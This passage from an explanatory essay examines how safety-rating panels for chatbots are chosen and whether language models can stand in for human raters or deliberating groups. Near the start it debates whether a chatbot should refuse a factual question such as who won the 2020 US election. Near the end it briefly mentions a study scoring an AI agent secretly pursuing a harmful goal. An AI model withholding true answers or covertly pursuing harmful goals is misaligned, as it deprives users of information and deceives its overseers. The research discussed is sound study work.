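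Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities, so a developer could use extension for a chatbot's tone and community evidence for offensive language. His most debatable example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but assigns the decision to answer or refuse to authority because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could then vote to withhold a true answer. Anyone who thinks accuracy shouldn't depend on a vote will want to treat the decision as a question of evidence.

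### Whose judgement, which experience, what mandate?

Extending the designers' judgement assumes that they share one. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. But a company's lawyers, engineers and safety staff might judge the locked-phone answer differently from one another. Before testing raters, a developer could have several designers label the test examples separately. If two designers agree on only 80% of the examples, a rater who agrees with one of them on 80% does as well as the other designer.

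The designers may also want the chatbot to follow community standards. Coyne argues that they should then choose raters who know the community rather than raters who think like the designers. The advantage of extension is that responsibility stays with the company. He warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents decisions as those of experts or the public while keeping much of the control.

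When ratings are used as evidence about a fact, differences between raters are useful if they bear on that fact. Adding raters also helps, but only under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that raters err independently and are each right more often than not. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because most people overlook the harm, adding more raters of the same kind makes the verdict worse, with a majority of five right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 right 15% of the time.

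Demographics are a rough guide to who has relevant experience, since they explain only about 5% of the differences in raters' overall harshness. A developer who wants to know how stalkers might misuse an answer should ask applicants whether they have dealt with stalking, rather than recruit more women and hope some of them have.

Authority is the hardest role to justify for a paid panel. Nobody elected the raters, so their authority would have to come from random selection, but people on labelling websites chose to sign up. It is also unclear which public they should represent. For example, teenagers have an obvious stake in the locked-phone answer, but the youngest raters in DIVE were 18.

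Another objection is that raters answer to the company that hires them. Coyne replies that an institution can create a body with power over it, as governments do with independent agencies. The reply is fair if the developer commits to following the panel's decisions before seeing them, but he notes that such a commitment is seldom explicit. He also gives jury learning, Gordon and colleagues' system for choosing whose votes count, as an example of authority. In that system, however, the developer allocates the seats and can see which jury would reverse a decision, so the developer seems to have more authority than the jurors.

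Majority rule can also leave the same people losing repeatedly. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can win on other issues. If 40% of the public favours teenagers' privacy, a random panel of 101 people would have a privacy majority only about 2% of the time. People who hold that view would lose nearly every vote on the subject, even if the developer drew the panel fairly. Coyne says that weighting votes by group may be appropriate under authority, but someone would have to justify the weights.

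### Does recruiting by identity make people spokespersons?

A developer who invites someone to a panel because she is a Black woman may seem to imply that she speaks for all Black women. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own work, since others could use data on cultural differences to stereotype individuals. They add that the cultural map they rely on may present cultures as fixed and stigmatise developing countries.

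*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) contains a good reply. The researchers estimate group averages and warn that an average difference in how people over 50 rate statements is not a claim about how any particular older person thinks. A developer can likewise use identity to decide whom to invite, then ask each person only for their own reaction.

Whether this answers the objection depends on the panel and its instructions. DIVE recruited many people from each group and asked how harmful they personally found each image and how harmful others would find it. It didn't ask what the rater's own group would think, so nobody had to speak for their group. STAR's example instructions did make matched raters spokespersons by asking them to judge from their group's perspective, and giving each group a single seat has the same effect.

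Recruiting people by identity can also place more of the work on the same people. The method in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* collects extra human ratings from the groups whose ratings language models predict least accurately, and these groups are often already marginalised. The work may also be distressing if the material attacks those groups, as it was for the Korean red-teamers.

### Would a clearer policy matter more than membership?

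Some disagreement disappears when raters know what rule to apply. Röttger and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024), distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, researchers discourage raters from using their own opinions because they want one consistent interpretation. In descriptive labelling, they invite raters' opinions to study how those opinions differ.

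The claim that policy matters more than who is on the panel is largely right for prescriptive labelling. If the policy allows the chatbot to help parents of children under 16, and this parent's child is 14, strict and lenient raters should give the same label. If they don't, the developer should probably fix the instructions before changing the panel.

But somebody has to decide that the limit is 16, so the question of who should rate becomes a question of who should write the policy. Coyne describes a method called Collective Constitutional AI that makes this choice openly. A group chosen to be representative writes the principles, and a language model applies them. A policy can also leave out a harm that its writers didn't think of, and well-trained raters will then consistently miss it.

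DIVE is the closest evidence, because its policy-trained raters passed many images that the diverse raters considered biased. But Rastogi and colleagues did not record the policy raters' demographics, so they can't separate the effects of training and background. In a better test, two panels of different makeup would both rate one set of images without a policy and then a new set with one. If the gap between the panels' ratings nearly disappeared under the policy, panel makeup would matter mainly when choosing who writes the policy.

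### What would a simulated rater have to get right?

The standard a language model must meet to replace raters depends on their role. If their role is to extend the designers' judgements, the model has to match the designers' labels. If they provide evidence, the model has to be accurate about facts or, for public opinion, reproduce the variation in people's answers, including the minority's. A model can't hold authority as a member of the public, because it isn't one. At most, it can provide evidence by predicting how the public would vote.

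Researchers already use models in place of human raters. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) introduces a test with 43,050 samples in 14 areas of safety, and uses models as raters to study how perceptions of safety vary between demographic contexts. The results apply to people only if the model raters judge safety as people in those contexts would.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this on DIVE in two ways. They first compared the outputs of two ready-made safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, with the policy raters' majority vote.

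| Type of image | Number of images | Both classifiers and the policy raters said safe | Both classifiers and the policy raters said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bias | 450 | 307 | 16 |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 | 51 |
| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 |

Judged against the diverse raters' verdicts, the classifiers and the policy raters all missed a large share of the bias images. Adding these classifiers to a policy-trained panel would therefore do little to fix its main weakness, which is missing bias. The policy raters missed so many images partly because of how the researchers chose them.

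In the second test, they asked a small Gemma model from Google to rate the images as a member of a particular group, such as an Asian woman aged 44 or over. They compared its ratings with that group's using a version of Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation averaged 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it, and adding example ratings did not raise it further. Leaving ties aside, demographic information raised the share of pairs that the model ordered as the raters did from about 51% to about 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

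The improvement was surprisingly even, between 0.19 and 0.23 for every gender, age group and ethnicity. If the model had learned something particular to each group, we might expect it to improve much more for some than for others. Describing a person may instead have made the model react more like people in general. Giving it the wrong description, such as a young man's for an older woman's ratings, would help to distinguish these explanations. The model was small even for 2025, so a larger one might do better.

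Earlier work had shown that personas can make a model's labels more varied without bringing them much closer to a group's own labels. Fröhling and colleagues had two models label posts as toxic or not, using 1,000 short descriptions of people as personas. The models' agreement with human majority labels varied much more with the personas than without them, and each persona's effect was fairly consistent. But when the researchers inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into otherwise neutral descriptions, average toxicity scores barely changed. On posts in African-American English, one model's averages were 3.39 and 3.43 on a five-point scale.

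More recent studies suggest why this is difficult. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) points out that a characteristic can predict people's labels well even when the people who share it include subgroups with opposite views. If older women gave an image a 4 and younger women gave it a 0, a persona described only as "a woman" could not represent both with a single answer.

Models can also produce differences between groups that don't appear in human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, found that changing a persona's job role or education shifted answers in the same direction as in human data and by roughly the right amount. Changing the persona's gender, however, produced a small effect absent from the human data. Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because their answers were similar, and a combination of them scored worse than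 every individual model.

### Predicting cultures, or finding the items to ask about

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict which items each of their four cultural quadrants would call unsafe. They trained two models on part of 7,119 items from three datasets, and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as raters from each quadrant would. They scored the predictions with F1:

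F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of items the model predicted unsafe that the quadrant also called unsafe, and recall is the share of the quadrant's unsafe items that the model found. If half the items are unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe has perfect recall and an F1 score of 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish safe items from unsafe ones.

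All four models beat this "always unsafe" strategy on DICES-990 and CREHate, but they did not consistently beat it on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. On D3, the models did worst for secular, survival-oriented cultures and traditional, self-expressive ones, scoring about the same as the strategy or lower. The researchers conclude that models should not replace raters from different cultures.

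Models were more useful for deciding which items to send to a varied panel. The researchers trained two models to distinguish sensitive items, which only one quadrant considered unsafe, from items that every quadrant considered safe. The better model scored 0.72, and the other scored 0.71, which was not significantly better than the baseline. The gain was modest, since the test had equal numbers of both kinds of item and labelling them all sensitive would have scored about 0.67.

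A model could still save money by choosing which items to send to the varied panel. One that catches 76% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 35% of safe ones would score about 0.72 on this test. Among 1,000 items, 100 of them sensitive, it would flag 391, including 76 sensitive ones. A random sample of 391 items would include only about 39. But the 24 sensitive items the model missed would never reach the people who object to them, so the developer should also send the panel a random sample of unflagged items. The developer would need human ratings to train the model in any case.

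### Do simulated groups deliberate like people?

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language models to re-create 100 real discussions in which groups of people worked on the Wason selection task. In this logic puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, and many people get it wrong.

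Each simulated group had one agent per human participant, and each agent started from that person's pre-discussion answer. All agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which made full agreement look rarer among humans, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. Of these human groups, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

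The agents' agreement was also a poor sign that they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Much of the agreement in reasoning mode arose without discussion. On the original puzzle, 91% of those groups gave identical answers even when the agents couldn't see each other's messages. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut full agreement from 87% to 31%. A developer who saw only the final answers could not tell whether the agents had persuaded each other or had independently solved the puzzle in the same way.

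Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They had groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, discuss a question and try to agree. The tasks included estimating the number of disks in a jar, predicting which conference papers human reviewers had accepted, and forecasting football results. In each task, the agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of the three models' initial answers. For the jars, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5.

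The mix of models mattered, because groups of three copies of one model did not gain significantly from talking in the jar and paper tasks. But a single model's averaged answers beat the mixed groups on jars, papers and football. The best model was Google's for jars and football and Anthropic's for papers, so a developer might not know in advance which one to trust.

These findings are compatible with Shao's because the studies measured different things. Shao asked whether simulated groups agree as often as the people they stand in for, while Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked whether discussion brings models closer to a known outcome. A simulated group that always found the right answer would do perfectly on Barrera-Lemarchand's measure but badly on Shao's, since real groups often fail. Shao's agents also all ran on one model and started from human answers, whereas the mixed groups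 contained three models that started from their own answers.

Mixed groups of models may therefore help with factual checks, such as whether the phone-unlocking method would work, but they are less suited to showing how opinions differ. After the models discussed the 100 conference papers, their private ratings exactly matched the agreed score for 82 of them, so little of any earlier disagreement remained. *Who Does What?* (2026), which studies the roles people give to models in decisions, also warns that using a model to voice minority opinions can flatten the identities it is supposed to represent.

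Neither study compared models' judgements of harm with people's. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had models rate how concerning an AI agent's behaviour was, but they checked the ratings against whether the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, not against human opinion. The closest evidence on a question without a correct answer is a small exploratory test by Shao, in which agents re-created discussions among 20 people in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents agreed less than the people did and moved less from their starting opinions. The test had only five groups, too few to establish a pattern, but its result is a reason not to correct for the error by assuming that simulated panels always agree too much.

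A developer might instead put a few models on a panel of people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied mixed groups that had to agree on shared expressions. With a small share of AI agents, people led the group to a consensus. With an intermediate share, the groups struggled to converge, and with a large share they converged strongly on the agents' expressions. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, but gradually gave in. If the same happened with safety ratings, models added to fill empty seats could also change the human raters' verdicts.
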